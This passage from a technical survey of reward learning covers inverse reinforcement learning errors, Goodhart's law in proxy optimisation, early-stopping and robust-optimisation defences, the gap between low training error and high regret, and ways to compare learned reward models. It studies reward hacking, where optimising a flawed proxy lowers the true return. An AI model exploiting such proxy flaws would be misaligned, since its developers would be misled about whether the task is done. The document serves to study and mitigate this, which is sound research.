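The error in the discount factor is small here, so the false rewards have to be large. With changes of 18 and −20, the detour would be worth only 0.2 and the agent would still go straight.

A large error in the dynamics can cause problems with ordinary rewards. In another of their examples, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any rightward movement and −1 for any leftward movement. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both give 1 on average for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left, so they produce the same behaviour. Without the slipping,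 the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a learner biased toward small or simple rewards might avoid them. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards, but note that the set still has to include the true reward.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine such a restriction with more varied data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded weights, and let the learner choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates the task. In the two-state example, demonstrations on the slippery floor would separate R1 from R4. Their algorithm cycles through the available dynamics until it has a reliable estimate, then picks the dynamics expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. After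 n rounds, the return lost in any of the available dynamics is roughly proportional to 1/n. In their experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. If the expert departs from the assumed model, the guarantee worsens only in proportion to the expert's suboptimality.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, which avoids having to choose a behavioural model. It cites a 2023 proof that, with continuous actions, tiny errors in the behavioural model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters.

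### When optimising a proxy starts to hurt

A reward that is somewhat wrong may still be useful if training stops in time. Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", suggests that optimising an imperfect proxy helps at first and later does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the polytope of policies. It measures how wrong the proxy is by the angle θ between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward increase most steeply across the polytope. This angle is a STARC distance in another form.

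Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, it follows the proxy's slope in a straight line, and if θ is below 90° the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face. The proxy return still rises, but more slowly, and the true return may start to fall. Each further turn takes the path farther from the direction of the proxy's slope, so the risk that the true return falls grows as training continues.

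This happens in the two-state example if R1 is the true reward and the proxy is R1 + R3, which also rewards the agent for changing state. The angle between the two reward functions is 53°, and the distance is 0.45.

| Stage of training | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 10 | 5 |
| Path reaches the edge of the triangle | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| Best policy for the proxy (back and forth) | 15.3 | 5.3 |

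Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that requires only the proxy and an upper limit on θ. For each training step, one divides the gain in proxy return by the distance that the policy's discounted visits move. One then divides the result by the steepest slope the proxy has anywhere in the polytope. Training stops when this ratio falls below sin θ. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round.)

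The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy's slope. A step lowers the true return only if it is more than 90° from the true reward's slope. If the true reward's slope is within θ of the proxy's, a step can lower the true return only when it is more than 90° − θ from the proxy's slope, which means the ratio is below sin θ.

In the example, the ratio is 1 until the path reaches the edge and 0.31 after that. Training stops at the edge, with a true return of 6.5, because the ratio falls below sin 53°, which is 0.80. But because the rule has to be safe for every reward within 53° of the proxy, it can stop training too early. If the true reward were R3, which is 37° from the proxy, stopping at the edge would give a return of 7.7, while further training would have reached 10.

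The experiments show the same trade-off. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on proxies at varying distances from the true reward, in grid, random and tree-shaped environments. The true return eventually fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost on average between 10% of the reward in random environments and 44% in grids with a cliff. Even in runs where the return fell, their fitted line implies that stopping early helped only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range of returns. The rule lost less reward when θ was small.

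The rule is therefore best suited to tasks where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. It also needs a reliable limit on θ, which is hard to get when the true reward is unknown. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from expert judgements, and warn that the guarantee no longer holds if it is too low. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that early stopping and similar defences only cap the gain, because they can't distinguish a policy that earned its reward from one that exploited a flaw.

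An alternative to stopping early is to look for the policy with the best return under the least favourable reward within an angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues show that this means maximising the proxy return minus a penalty for visits that don't contribute to it. The penalty's weight is proportional to tan θ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also optimises against worst-case rewards, and trains a classifier to estimate how a policy's visits differ from those of a reference policy.

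Other recent work measures how far the policy has moved rather than how far apart the rewards are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a policy's distance from its starting point to bound how much a proxy can overestimate that policy. The bound assumes a known limit on the error at each distance, and finding such a limit for a real evaluator is a separate problem. For language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward either always moves in the same direction as optimisation gets stronger or changes direction only once.

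### Low training error and high regret

Developers seldom know the angle between a learned reward and the true one, but they can measure the learned reward's error on labelled data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied what this error implies about regret in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They measure the error as the average absolute difference between the two rewards over the data, divided by the range of the true reward's values.

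*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that if the data cover every state and action, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward can have an error that low and still lead to high regret. In the two-state example, suppose that 1% of the data are steps out of B, split equally between the two actions. R3 then has an average error of only 0.01, yet an agent that optimises it loses 47% of the range of returns.

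To keep the regret below a tenth of the range, the average error e must be below 0.00025, which is a fortieth of R3's error. Each action in B makes up 0.5% of the data, so an average error of e allows an error of 200e on one of them. With γ = 0.9, that could change a policy's return by 2,000e and the regret by 4,000e.

More varied data doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose an environment has a hundred bad policies with no state-action pairs in common. Whatever the data distribution, at least one of these policies covers no more than 1% of the data. A learned reward could give the highest possible value to everything that policy does and be correct everywhere else. Its average error would be at most 0.01, but the bad policy would be optimal under it. Language models may well have this problem, since there are many unrelated ways to give a bad answer. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems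 when training penalises moving away from a reference policy, as is usual for chatbots.

Even with complete coverage, this error can be very different from a STARC distance. R2 has an average error of 5 over the four possible transitions, although it is a perfect substitute for R1. The error can also be small for two rewards that describe opposite tasks. If we add shaping with a potential of 1,000 in B to both R1 and −R1, the results differ by 1 on average and their values span about 1,900. The error is then about 0.0005, while the STARC distance is 1.

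However, a STARC distance isn't a practical replacement for training error, because it requires the true reward over the whole environment. An estimate based on the same narrow data as the training error can miss the same mistakes.

Stronger assumptions lead to more optimistic results. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that in most states the best action is clearly better than the rest. The learned reward then ranks a wrong action highest with probability at most a constant times a power of its squared error. That error is measured over every action in each state, so it includes the bad actions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the training comparisons to account for the change in distribution, and proves an error bound for the reweighted method.

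### Testing many models against a stand-in

Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in when the true reward is expensive. The stand-in has to be made only once, however many models one compares with it. If it is within ε of the true reward, each model's distance to the stand-in differs from its distance to the true reward by at most ε.

The stand-in's distance from the true reward, which is at most ε, limits how finely one can rank models. With ε = 0.05, a model measured at 0.12 is between 0.07 and 0.17 from the true reward, and one measured at 0.20 is between 0.15 and 0.25, so their order is uncertain. To be sure of the order, the measured distances have to differ by more than 2ε. A model can also be better than the stand-in without the measurement showing it, because a perfect model could be measured at ε, and so could a model whose true distance is 2ε.

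Establishing ε is the hard part, because it still requires comparing the stand-in with the true reward. For a language reward model, this could take 8,000 human judgements, with people scoring eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. After that, evaluating a new model requires only the model's own scores and no more human judgements. The judgements have to cover the kinds of responses that later models might overrate. Otherwise ε will be too small, and the error will affect every later comparison.

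### Clustering models when there is no true reward

Without a true reward or a stand-in for it, researchers can still look for clusters of learned rewards and give the larger clusters more weight. Gleave and colleagues add that if someone examines one model in a cluster with interpretability tools, some of the assurance this provides extends to its neighbours through the regret bound.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true reward, but two models that are 0 apart could both be at any distance from it. Ten models trained only on steps out of A could all generalise to R3, at distance 0 from each other and 0.71 from R1. Ten inverse reinforcement learning methods that assume the same wrong discount factor could also agree on a wrong reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues had correct labels to check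 their results when they used distances to identify agents, but a developer who clusters models has none.

The variety of a cluster's members is therefore stronger evidence than their number. Ten preference models trained on one dataset share the same labellers, and so the same blind spots. If a model trained on demonstrations and another trained on different people's ratings fall into the same cluster, fewer shared mistakes could explain the agreement. The comparison also has to include transitions where a faulty reward might differ from the true one, since even Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's data.
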